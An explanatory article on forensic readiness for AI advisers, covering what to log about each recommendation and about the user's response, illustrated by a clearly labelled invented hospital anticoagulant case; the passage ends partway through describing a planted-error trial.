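# Forensic readiness for AI advisers: logging, traceability and incident review in high-stakes use

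## What forensic readiness means for an AI adviser

Forensic readiness is the preparation an organisation makes before an incident so that investigators can collect and use credible digital evidence at the lowest practical cost. The idea comes from computer security, where the usual incident was an intrusion. It applies just as well to an AI adviser, which is a deployed system whose output informs a person's decision. An AI adviser is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Hospitals, banks and public offices use such systems. When the advice contributes to harm, somebody has to conduct an incident review, a structured inquiry into what happened, why, and what should change. Much of the evidence reviewers need is lost within moments of the answer unless the organisation has arranged to keep it.

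### Tan, Rowlingson and the two aims

John Tan, of the security company @stake, coined the term. In *Forensic Readiness*, Tan (2001) aimed to maximise the ability to collect credible digital evidence and to minimise the cost of forensics during incident response. His cost figures came from a contest in which 13 participants analysed disk images of a computer that intruders had broken into. The intruders had spent about two hours on the machine, and working out what they had done took 40 billable hours on average, excluding the time needed to detect the intrusion, copy the disks and repair the system. One contest is weak evidence for a general ratio of investigation time to intrusion time. Tan's more useful estimate was that a single lead, such as the time of an alarm, could halve an 80-hour search.

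The two aims conflict. Tan wrote that "what is not logged is lost", but conceded that disk space and staff hours are limited and that logging everything ends in an unmanageable mess, so somebody has to choose in advance what to log. To make evidence credible, which volume alone does not do, Tan wanted logs kept on a different machine from the one under suspicion, several sources that agree with one another, and a chain of custody. This is a document that tracks who had access to a piece of evidence, when, and ideally why, from the moment anyone first regards it as evidence until it is presented in court.

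Collie notes in *A Strategic Model for Forensic Readiness* (2018) that Tan named the concept without defining it. In *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004), Robert Rowlingson merged the two aims by defining forensic readiness as the ability to make the most of digital evidence while keeping the cost of an investigation down.

Rowlingson's ten steps start with the needs of the business before moving to its technical systems. An organisation works out which situations would require evidence, lists the sources it has, and decides what it must collect. It sets up a lawful and secure way to gather that evidence and a policy for storing and handling it. It targets its monitoring at major incidents and defines when a suspicion becomes a formal investigation. It trains staff in their role in handling evidence. It then documents each incident as an evidence-based case, and lawyers review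 the response.

### One recommendation, from question to decision

A hypothetical case shows what these steps would have to cover for an AI adviser. A hospital provides an adviser to its clinicians. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the company that supplies the model is the provider. A clinician asks what dose of an anticoagulant to give a patient. Anticoagulants prevent blood clots but raise the risk of bleeding. The adviser recommends a dose, the clinician accepts it, and the patient bleeds. The adviser's document store held both the current version of the hospital's anticoagulation guideline and a superseded one.

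The clinician saw a question and an answer. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, that even people who think they are dealing directly with a model are using a larger system, with software that runs before, during and after the model. In the hospital, the path from question to answer is roughly as follows.

Forensic readiness begins with storing the clinician's exact words, along with who typed them and when. Without those words, an investigator cannot tell whether the question mentioned the patient's weight or kidney function.

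The software places a system prompt before the question, containing standing instructions from the deployer or the provider, such as to prefer hospital guidelines to the model's general knowledge. Staff edit these instructions from time to time, so without a dated copy, an investigator can read only the current wording, which may differ from the wording used when the question was asked.

The next step is retrieval, in which a search program fetches passages from the document store and adds them to the text for the model. It may have fetched the current guideline, the superseded one, pieces of both, or neither. The contents of the store show only what was available to the search, so they can't establish what it fetched. They also change. If an administrator finds the old guideline after the incident and deletes it to prevent further errors, the deletion also removes evidence that the guideline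 was in the store.

The model may also make tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a query to the laboratory system for the latest kidney test. Laboratories correct and update results, so the same query a week later may return a different number. Only a stored copy of the request and its result shows which number the model received. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) likewise says researchers should record each call with its arguments and result.

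All of this goes into the context window, the full text that the model receives for one answer. Most chat systems keep no state between turns, as *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) explains, and send the whole conversation to the model again with every new question. The software assembles a new context window each time and may shorten or drop some of the material if it is too long. An investigator who has every piece separately therefore still does not know whether the model received the paragraph on kidney function. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) observe in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the assembled text usually disappears with the request unless the serving software logs or intercepts it.

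The model has a version, and its sampling settings control how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Under many settings, the same context window yields different answers on different runs. Providers may also update or retire a model without notice. If nobody recorded the version and settings, replay (running the adviser again on the recorded inputs) may test a different model from the one that advised the clinician. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live when an error occurred. They illustrate the claim with constructed scenarios rather than a count. In one, a health system reviews delayed follow-ups among patients whose notes an AI system had drafted, and finds version and settings information scattered across vendor documents, configuration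 files and email threads.

An output filter may then block or rewrite part of the model's output. If the hospital keeps only the filtered text, its investigators may blame the model for leaving out a warning that the filter removed. The page can also display a warning at the bottom of a long answer or behind a link. Once the hospital has redesigned the page, investigators can no longer tell from the stored answer what was on the clinician's screen.

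The human decision comes last. The prescribing system records the dose the clinician ordered, but it may not record that an AI adviser proposed it, or whether the clinician opened the guideline, changed the figure, or already had the same dose in mind.

A saved chat transcript covers very little of this path. Staeves and colleagues list fourteen kinds of trace that the use of an AI system can leave, not counting those from its development and deployment, and chat history appears as an example under one of them. The same question and answer, word for word, could also result from different failures. The model may have faithfully followed the superseded guideline, garbled the current one, or worked correctly from a wrong kidney result. The hospital would need to clean up its document store in the first case, reconsider the model in the second and repair the laboratory link in the third. *A Lifecycle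 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that the root cause of an incident may combine the user's wording, the model's behaviour, the state of the document store and the result of a tool call.

In this respect an AI adviser is a harder case than Tan's. His contestants had a disk, on which even deleted files often survive, and with enough paid hours they could work out from it what had happened. A context window that nobody saved can't be recovered, however long an investigator works. Only an advice record can survive, meaning everything stored about one piece of advice: its inputs, sources and settings, the output, and what the user did with it.

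### What an investigator would ask

An investigator who came to the hospital a week after the bleed would want to know at least the following:

- What exactly did the clinician ask, and which facts about the patient reached the model?
- Were those facts correct at that moment?
- Which guideline did the search return: the current version, the superseded one, parts of both, or neither?
- What did the system prompt tell the model to do when documents conflict, and had anyone changed it recently?
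- Which model version produced the recommendation, and under which settings?
- Did the text on the screen match the text that the model produced?
- Did the clinician check the dose against anything else, and would the prescription have been the same without the adviser?
- Why was the superseded guideline still in the store, and whose job was it to remove it?
- Did other patients receive doses from the same source?
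- Did the dose cause the bleeding?
- Has anyone altered or deleted a relevant record since?

Investigators cannot answer all of these questions from logs. Patients on a correct dose of an anticoagulant sometimes bleed too, so the harm does not by itself show that the advice was wrong, and only a medical judgement can connect the two. The questions about responsibility need different records. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a similar inquiry at a bank whose assistant pointed a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. They ask for the approvals behind the deployment and for any emergency fixes, with the name of whoever authorised them.

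### Monitoring, auditing, observability and explainability

A hospital that uses an AI adviser probably already monitors it in some way. This monitoring helps with forensic readiness, but it is designed to answer other questions, and managers may mistake it for readiness itself.

Monitoring means watching the system live so that staff can step in when something seems to be going wrong, for example when high-dose recommendations suddenly increase. Auditing means checking the system against a standard. An auditor might find that the hospital has no procedure for withdrawing old guidelines. That would be a serious finding, but it would not show whether the missing procedure affected this patient.

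Engineers use the term "observability" for the telemetry that helps them keep software running by showing which components are slow, failing or expensive. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), the common products for language-model applications collect traces of each step, evaluation results, response times and counts of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), but they collect the inputs and outputs themselves only "in some configurations". A hospital can therefore monitor its AI adviser's performance in detail without keeping a copy of what it recommended. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) treats such telemetry as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, since a trace can help reconstruct the steps without settling whether there is enough evidence about a particular decision.

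Explainability techniques are used to find which features of an input push a model towards a given output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that these techniques usually explain a model's behaviour in general, and that preserving evidence of one past incident is a separate task. In the hospital, the techniques also can be used only if someone has kept the original input.

Forensic readiness means that an organisation can show what happened in a particular case to someone who has reason to doubt the organisation, such as a court, a regulator or a patient's family.

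The literature does not separate these terms so neatly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" for the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an AI agent's actions during and after the event, which comes close to readiness. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), the test of a record is likewise whether it is sufficient to determine what happened, whether that complied with policy, and who was responsible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) draws perhaps the most practical distinction, between ordinary logs and audit records. Developers add ordinary logs ad hoc for their own debugging, with no guarantee that the entries are complete. Audit records, as the paper defines them, have a fixed structure and no gaps. They are tamper-evident, meaning that later changes are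 detectable though not necessarily preventable, and they remain usable for someone who comes to them long afterwards with only partial access to the system.

The fullest possible log is not necessarily the best one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that an exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to the user, inaccessible to the person harmed, or unconnected to any body that can order a remedy. The objection is sound, and it is a reason to start as Rowlingson does, by deciding who will need the evidence and for what before deciding what to keep.

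### AI forensics

The research field closest to this topic is called "AI forensics", a term with two senses. In much of the literature, it means using AI to help investigators, for instance by sorting seized files. It can also mean investigating AI systems themselves, which is the sense that matters for AI advisers.

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed the field in this second sense. They defined it as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems, and they wanted its findings to stand up in court. Investigators would establish where the failure took place, what sequence of events led to it, whether anyone acted maliciously, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. Staeves and colleagues object that the word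 "failures" leaves out cases in which an AI system did not fail but still holds evidence, such as when someone used it to commit a crime. The hospital case raises the same problem. If the model applied the superseded guideline correctly, it is debatable whether the AI system failed, but the hospital needs an investigation either way.

The definition also predates the systems now in use. Baggili and Behzadan wrote mostly about training data, models and the hardware beneath them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this early work has little on document stores, serving software or the actions of AI agents, where recent incidents tend to arise. They describe a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, the model's provider and a regulator all investigate, and they reach conclusions with different levels of confidence because each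 has access to different parts of the system. They present this in a position paper and acknowledge that their workflow has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, argues that regulators should make sure AI systems are open to examination, and that the digital forensics community should help define what makes a record of such a system useful as evidence.

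Staeves and colleagues paired each kind of trace with the questions it might help to answer and judged whether present methods suffice. They found that investigators need new techniques to determine how training data affected a finished model. They judged established digital forensics techniques to be enough to establish what a user did and what actions the AI system took, provided that the traces exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say much the same of request and response logs, where the main constraint is often whether the logs exist at all. They regard adoption as the harder problem for readiness, because organisations will need logging and version records that are cheap and switched on by default.

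## What to record about each piece of advice

A hospital that doesn't plan what to record has only what its software saves by default, and that varies widely. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on a person's own computer. Murtuza installed each on clean Windows and Linux machines, entered ten scripted prompts, shut the machine down and searched a copy of the disk.

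LM Studio saves conversations in readable files, from which Murtuza recovered all ten prompts with their answers, the times and the name of the model. Ollama saves what a user types at its command line, so Murtuza found the prompts but not the answers. An interactive session with llama.cpp left no prompts on the disk. Prompts survived only if the user had included them in the command that starts the program, because the operating system keeps a history of commands.

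Ollama's history also omits any prompt that another program sends to it, while LM Studio stores such prompts separately. A hospital's AI adviser would be such a program, so the anticoagulant question would not appear in Ollama's history. The experiment was small, covered versions from August 2025 and left out servers, and Murtuza's text and tables give different locations for LM Studio's document cache. But the main result doesn't depend on those details. Each program's developers decided for their own reasons what to save, and a deployer can't count on their choices suiting an investigator.

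### The fields and the questions they answer

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for telemetry, already has common names for many of the fields an advice record needs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, searches of a document store and the use of tools. It is meant for people who keep software running, so it lacks some things an investigator would want.

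The record starts with identifiers for the piece of advice, the conversation, the user, the patient and the installation of the adviser that answered, so that an investigator can find it among thousands. Each step also needs its own timestamp from synchronised clocks. If the laboratory corrected a kidney result at 14:05, the timestamps show whether the adviser fetched the result before or after the correction.

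To establish what text the model received, the deployer should store the context window exactly as the software sent it, as one continuous text, even if it also stores the parts. A chat history is not enough, because the software may change the text before the model receives it. LM Studio, for example, wraps the user's words in a template, and Murtuza notes that the final text may differ from the saved conversation. The program can display the final text as a live stream, but the stream is lost unless the user redirects it to a file. A hospital that calls a provider's model over the internet can record the request it sent but not anything the provider's software added. It should therefore keep the identifier that the provider attaches to each response, so that it can ask the provider for the matching record.

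The record should include the system prompt's full text as well as its version number, since the file that the number points to may have been overwritten. An investigator can then see what the adviser was told to do when two documents conflicted. OpenTelemetry has a field for instructions that the software passes separately from the chat history, but instructions inside the history go into the messages field, so an investigator has to look in both.

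For every passage that the search returned, the record should contain the document's identifier, version and hash; the passage's text, rank and score; and whether the software put the passage into the context window. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording the documents is optional, and each entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the hospital's document store uses one identifier for all versions of the anticoagulation guideline, an entry with only those two fields won't show whether the search returned the current version or a superseded one. A version label would show this, and a hash would show it even if somebody had mislabelled the file. Rank and score help explain why the search placed one document above another. The record should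 include passages that the software retrieved but left out of the context window, because they show whether the search found the right guideline.

The record of each tool call needs the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the time. In the hospital, these fields show whose kidney function the adviser looked up and what number came back. The record should also include the number's unit and the date of the blood sample, because a result from last year may be useless. OpenTelemetry's fields for arguments and results are optional. According to OpenTelemetry, application code often runs tools directly, in which case the hospital's developers may have to write the recording step themselves.

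The record should include both the model name the software requested and the name of the model that answered. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613", and only the longer name identifies a particular release. The provider's name is less reliable, because the recording software fills it in from the information available to it and some services pass requests on to models that other companies host. Replay also requires the sampling settings and the seed, if the software set one. A seed is a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices. Reusing it makes the same answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

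The log needs three entries for the output: the text the model produced, anything the filter did to it, and the text shown on the screen. If a warning is missing from the screen and the filter did not remove it, the model's finish reason may explain why. "Stop" means the model ended its answer normally, and "length" means the answer hit a size limit, perhaps before the warning. OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call go no further than the model's output, so the hospital has to add the displayed text itself.

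Errors and retries can explain why an answer rests on less information than it should. If the laboratory system did not respond in time, the software may have tried again, switched to another source or gone ahead without a kidney result. The record therefore needs an entry for each attempt, including failed ones.

A simple comparison of token counts can reveal that part of a record is missing. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the number of input tokens, whether or not the text is also recorded. If the provider counted 4,000 tokens and the stored context window has only 2,500, counted the same way, the record lacks some of the input.

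### The record of the anticoagulant recommendation

A completed record for the hospital's case might look like this. All the values, including the doses, are invented. The record ends with the advice shown on screen, because what the clinician did next needs separate fields.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | advice 20417; trace 8f3c…; clinician 2281; patient 90356; ward adviser, live system |
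| Question | 12 March 2026, 14:02:07: "What dose of the anticoagulant should this patient start on?" |
| System prompt | version 14, full text, hash 7c1e… |
| Search query | "anticoagulant starting dose" |
| Passage ranked 1 | guideline AC-DOSE, version 3, section 4, full text, hash a91f…, score 0.91, included |
| Passage ranked 2 | guideline AC-MONITOR, version 2, section 1, full text, hash 03bd…, score 0.89, included |
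| Passage ranked 3 | guideline AC-DOSE, version 4, section 4, full text, hash e650…, score 0.88, dropped (limit of two passages) |
| Tool call | 14:02:08, laboratory query for patient 90356, creatinine clearance; result 42 ml/min, sample taken at 06:40 that day |
| Context window | full text as sent, 3,912 tokens |
| Model | requested "clinical-large"; answered by "clinical-large-2026-02-11" |
| Settings | temperature 0.2 (low randomness); limit of 600 tokens; no seed |
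| Raw output | 14:02:11: "Start on 20 mg once daily."; finish reason "stop" |
| Filter | ran, made no change |
| Displayed output | same as raw output; page layout 5.2 |
| Errors and retries | none |

Only the version field for the top-ranked passage shows that the system retrieved the superseded guideline. The recorded version is 3, but version 4 had been in force since January.

The other fields show the consequences. Suppose version 3 sets a dose of 20 mg for anyone whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is above 30 ml/min, and version 4 lowers the dose to 15 mg for anyone below 50. This patient's value was 42. The model correctly applied the text it received, but that text was out of date. The search also found version 4 but ranked it third, and the software had room for only two passages. The hospital therefore needs to remove version 3 from the search.

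A question-and-answer log would contain only the clinician's sentence and "Start on 20 mg once daily." A reviewer who compared that answer with the current guideline and the patient's chart would find it wrong and would probably conclude that the model had made a mistake. The log would also do little to help the reviewer find other patients at risk. With full records, the reviewer could search for AC-DOSE version 3 and find every answer whose context window included it.

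### Traces and spans

The fields in this record come from several programs, each of which may keep its own log on its own machine. Engineers link these logs with a trace identifier, which the software assigns to the clinician's request and each program passes to the next. Each timed step in the trace is called a span, and it has its own identifier and that of the span that started it. The hospital's trace would have an outer span for the whole request and inner spans for the search, the laboratory query, the model call and the filter. If the clinician asks a follow-up question, a conversation identifier connects the two traces.

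This works only if every program takes part. A gateway is a program that sits between an organisation's software and the models it calls. It can record the model traffic that passes through it, but, as Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, it misses searches and tool calls that take another route. A hospital with excellent gateway logs could therefore still have no separate record of which guideline its search returned.

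The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are also unfinished. Wang, who writes for TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms the move. As of 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release, so field names may change again. OpenTelemetry has also told developers of existing recording libraries not to switch to newer names by default, so two libraries in one hospital may use different names for the same fact. The advice record should state which version of the conventions each program followed.

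A more serious gap for an investigator is that the content itself may be missing. OpenTelemetry says that recording software "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, messages and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the search query, the retrieved documents and the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* likewise lists the full content of prompts and answers as recorded "when opted in". In sample code for OpenAI's library from Greptime (2026), a database company, the developer also has to enable content capture explicitly.

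With default settings, the trace of the anticoagulant question would contain times, model names, sampling settings, token counts and the finish reason. It would show that the adviser searched the document store and queried the laboratory, but it would not include the question, the guideline, the kidney result or the answer.

A hospital can capture content in two ways. It can write the text into the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to situations where volume is manageable and either no privacy rules apply or the storage meets them, such as testing before release. Or it can store the text separately and put only a reference in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage suits an AI adviser better because engineers can then look at the telemetry without reading patients' details. Before the conventions moved,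 they still listed a common way of writing these references as a task to be done, so the hospital would have to choose its own method and document it.

### The recommendation as a PROV graph

A trace records the order of the steps and which step started which. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a piece of data, a document or a model, and recording it requires a different kind of link. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013.

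PROV describes the world in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a guideline or an answer. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as a search does. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The standard also has fixed names for the links between them. In the hospital's case, a small graph would contain these links:

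- The answer *wasGeneratedBy* the model call.
- The model call *used* the context window, and *wasAssociatedWith* the model release of 11 February.
- The context window *wasGeneratedBy* the assembly step.
- The assembly step *used* the clinician's question, system prompt version 14, the kidney result and two passages.
- The top-ranked passage *wasDerivedFrom* AC-DOSE version 3.
- AC-DOSE version 4 *wasRevisionOf* version 3.
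- AC-DOSE version 3 *wasAttributedTo* the hospital's anticoagulation committee.
- The question *wasAttributedTo* the clinician, who *actedOnBehalfOf* the hospital.

An investigator can follow the links from the answer back to version 3, where the revision link shows that a newer version existed. They can then follow the links forward from version 3 to every answer linked to it, and so to the other patients. However, the graph shows only that the passage was in the context window, not that the model relied on it.

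Software can build much of such a graph from a trace because each span corresponds roughly to an activity, but the entities are harder to recover. A trace recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings would include most of the activities in the hospital's graph but hardly any of the entities, which are the documents and texts that connect those activities.

### Approvals, evaluations and updates

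Version 3 was still in the document store on 12 March because of decisions that people made over the preceding months. The record of 12 March does not cover those decisions, so they need a separate log.

Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail for records of this kind. It covers a model from the choice of training data through evaluation and deployment to daily operation. Software adds an entry when, for example, somebody starts to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), completes a deployment or changes the configuration. People add entries for their own decisions, which may be approvals, waivers (permission to depart from the usual controls within set limits) or attestations (such as a statement that an evaluation is complete). Each human entry names the person responsible and gives a reason.

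All entries share the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, and hashes that help expose later alterations. A sector could add its own rules. High-risk uses might require approval before anyone completes a deployment.

At the hospital, such a log might show that the anticoagulation committee approved version 4 on 8 January and that a pharmacist uploaded it on 12 January, but have no entry for withdrawing version 3. It might also show that the provider updated the model on 11 February and that the hospital re-ran its evaluation a week later, using test questions that never involved two versions of the same guideline. The investigator would then know to examine the procedure for replacing guidelines and the design of the tests. The missing entry would count as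 evidence only if the hospital could show that the document store logs every withdrawal.

Ojewale and colleagues say that a deployer should treat prompts and search indexes as versioned assets, so that each change has a name and a time attached. A search index usually holds its own copies of passages, and these may remain after a file is deleted until somebody rebuilds the index, so the log should include rebuilds as well as uploads and deletions. The hospital should also archive superseded documents where the adviser cannot retrieve them. The design's core fields have no place for an individual document, so the guideline's version would have to go in the free-form details, where it is harder to search. Version labels should also be precise. In the sample entry that Ojewale and colleagues print, a dataset's version is "latest", which will not identify anything once a newer one exists.

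They have also built part of the design as an open-source Python library that records training runs using tools from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Managers can enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool, and another function checks whether anyone has altered the log. Another component records each request to a running model, but it keeps only hashes of the request and response, the response time, some technical details and, optionally, a short preview of the text.

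Hashes alone are not enough to investigate a piece of advice. A hash can confirm that a copy kept elsewhere matches the original text, but nobody can recover a lost context window from it. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text for privacy, and expect the entries to point to fuller internal logs with stricter access. The hospital would have to build those logs itself.

They report no trial in a working organisation and give no measurements to support the claim that the library adds only modest overhead. They leave open how auditors and regulators would use the trail in practice. They also caution that a trail can show the order of events without showing that one caused another.

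### Storage, sampling and truncation

Tan worried about disk space in 2001, but it's no longer much of an obstacle for text. If the hospital's adviser handles 2,000 consultations a day and each advice record takes up 60 kB, enough for about 10,000 words of English, the records add up to 120 MB a day, or about 44 GB a year. Even if they were ten times as large, a year's worth would fit on one ordinary disk. Images and audio would need more space, and copies, access controls and staff cost more than the disk does. Still, the price of storage is not a good enough reason for a hospital to discard records of high-stakes advice.

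Many logging systems discard records anyway, because engineers set them up to monitor the service as a whole. They keep a random sample of traces, perhaps 1%, which is enough to estimate how long answers take. But an investigator needs one particular trace, which would have only a 1% chance of being kept. If 40 patients received doses based on version 3, the chance that the sample included even one of their records would be about one in three.

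More selective sampling does not necessarily help. Some systems decide at the start of a request whether to keep its record. For a model call, the details OpenTelemetry recommends having available at that point are the type of operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port. None of these distinguishes a question about an anticoagulant from a request to reword a letter. Other systems wait until requests have finished and keep the records of slow and failed ones, but harmful advice is often delivered at normal speed and without errors. The anticoagulant recommendation took four seconds and produced no error, so such a system could well discard its record.

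The hospital can sample its telemetry and still keep all of its advice records. OpenTelemetry provides for a hook, a piece of the hospital's own code that receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call and can send them to a separate store. Recording software that supports the hook should run it whether or not the sampling system keeps the span. If only the span holds the reference to the stored text, that reference will be lost when the span is dropped, so the stored text should itself include the trace and advice identifiers. The hook receives only the model call, so the hospital needs another way to keep the details of searches and tool calls.

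Truncation can do as much damage and is harder to notice. OpenTelemetry allows recording software to shorten individual messages, and the systems that store telemetry often limit field size. The context window for the anticoagulant question would be roughly 16 kB. If the logging system kept only the first 4 kB, the record might contain the whole system prompt but neither the guideline nor the kidney result. Because the shortened text can still look complete, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the adviser never received the kidney result.

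The adviser's own software may also shorten the context before sending it to the model, and the record must preserve that cut exactly because it affects the answer. To distinguish this cut from any made by the logging system, the hospital should record the length and hash of the text as sent to the model, and mark any field that the logging system has shortened. It should do the same when the hook removes names or other personal details. OpenTelemetry specifies that the recording software should run the hook before recording the messages, so the text in the span may differ from the text that the model received.

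## Recording what the human user saw and decided

The record of 12 March ends with "Start on 20 mg once daily" on the clinician's screen, and the hospital's prescribing system contains an order for 20 mg. These records don't show that the advice caused the order. Version 4 of the guideline had been in force only since January, so a clinician who had learned version 3 might have remembered 20 mg and asked the adviser only to confirm it. The adviser's log would look the same in either case.

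A log cannot show whether advice caused a decision, because it cannot record what the person would have decided without the advice. Researchers therefore compare groups. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked whether physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments by comparing the notes of those who had its help with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This suggests that the physicians as a group were not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale, though a few may still have copied a great deal.

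An investigator at the hospital has one clinician and one order, with no comparison group. The nearest substitute is a note of what the clinician intended before seeing the advice. Researchers who study advice-taking routinely record this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a person makes a first prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision.

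*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that depend on the user's first answer. "Switch fraction" is how often people give up their first answer for the adviser's, and "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the adviser's answer. A clinician who intended 10 mg, received advice of 20 mg and ordered 15 mg moved half the distance, so the weight of advice is 0.5. If the clinician already intended 20 mg, the weight can't be calculated, but the advice may still have persuaded the clinician not to look up the dose.

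### The human-side fields

The hospital's record already includes the displayed text and the version of the page layout. It should also include which panels were open, how far the clinician scrolled, and which warnings or confidence labels appeared, so that reviewers can determine what was visible.

Labels like these can change decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An investigator who had only the recommendations would be missing information that affected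 the result.

The record should show when the answer appeared on the screen, which may be later than when the model finished it. Advice that appeared after the clinician signed the order cannot have caused it. The record should also show which sources the clinician opened and when, and the clinician's first judgment if the hospital asked for one.

The log needs more than two possible values for the user's response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the options open to an air traffic controller who receives an AI recommendation: accept it, override it, modify it, ask someone else to verify it, temporarily switch off the function, or escalate the matter to technical support. A hospital could use much the same list but should add "no response", because a clinician may close the window without accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The log can also include the user's stated reason.

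The last field is the final action, taken from the system of record, which here is the prescribing system. The order should include the advice's identifier so that an investigator does not have to match the two by time and patient. This field should also include later changes, since a pharmacist may correct a dose before a nurse gives it. The invented record for the anticoagulant case might continue as follows.

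| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Display | 14:02:12; whole answer visible; source list collapsed; no warning |
| Time in view | 19 seconds in the active window |
| Sources opened | none |
| First judgment | not requested |
| Response | "accept", 14:02:31 |
| Reason | not requested |
| Final action | 14:03:05, order 77310, 20 mg once daily, linked to advice 20417 |
| Later changes | none; nurse gave first dose at 18:00 |

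The clinician accepted the advice without opening the source list, the only place on the page that showed the guideline's version number. The record does not show whether the clinician would have ordered 20 mg anyway, because the hospital did not ask for the clinician's own judgment before showing the advice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The opposite error is rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the two errors over-reliance and under-reliance. An organisation that looks for only one may make the other worse, for example by warning staff so often that they start to ignore an adviser that is usually right.

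Cases differ by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. The table takes its names for the four combinations from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) and adds the records an investigator would need in each.

| | The clinician followed the advice | The clinician did not follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice was right** | Correct adherence. The first judgment shows whether the advice changed anything. | Detrimental override. The display log shows whether the clinician could have seen the advice, and the reason may show why they rejected it. |
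| **The advice was wrong** | Detrimental adherence. The first judgment shows whether the clinician gave up a better answer, and the display and source logs show what might have warned them. | Corrective override. The reason and the sources opened may show how the clinician caught the error. |

Choosing the correct row for a case requires a medical judgment based on the guideline in force and the facts available at the time. The machine-side record supplies much of the information for that judgment. Choosing the correct column requires knowing the final action and the response, if there is one.

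In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected nearly all these records in an experiment. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions unaided, read a language-model assistant's answer with its cited sources, judge whether each source supported it, and then give a final answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

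A log of only the final answers would not have distinguished those 23 from the 105 that were wrong from start to finish. The published counts also imply that the assistant had been right in six of the 23, so the physician cannot have been following bad advice in those cases. A change of mind straight after the advice thus does not prove that the advice influenced it. The study had no group that reconsidered without help, so some of the corrections may also have come from a second look.

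Sources could also lead physicians to abandon a correct answer. Among physicians who started out right and then met a wrong answer, those who saw no support for the wrong answer in the sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source supported it. The comparison is not randomised, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, but it affects how an investigator should read a "source opened" entry. If the clinician in the hospital had opened the link, section 4 of version 3 would have confirmed 20 mg. The log should therefore record what the source page displayed, including any version date or notice that the document was out of date.

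### Trials with planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* credits a study by Dratsch and colleagues with the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine before language models. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes the bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

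*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

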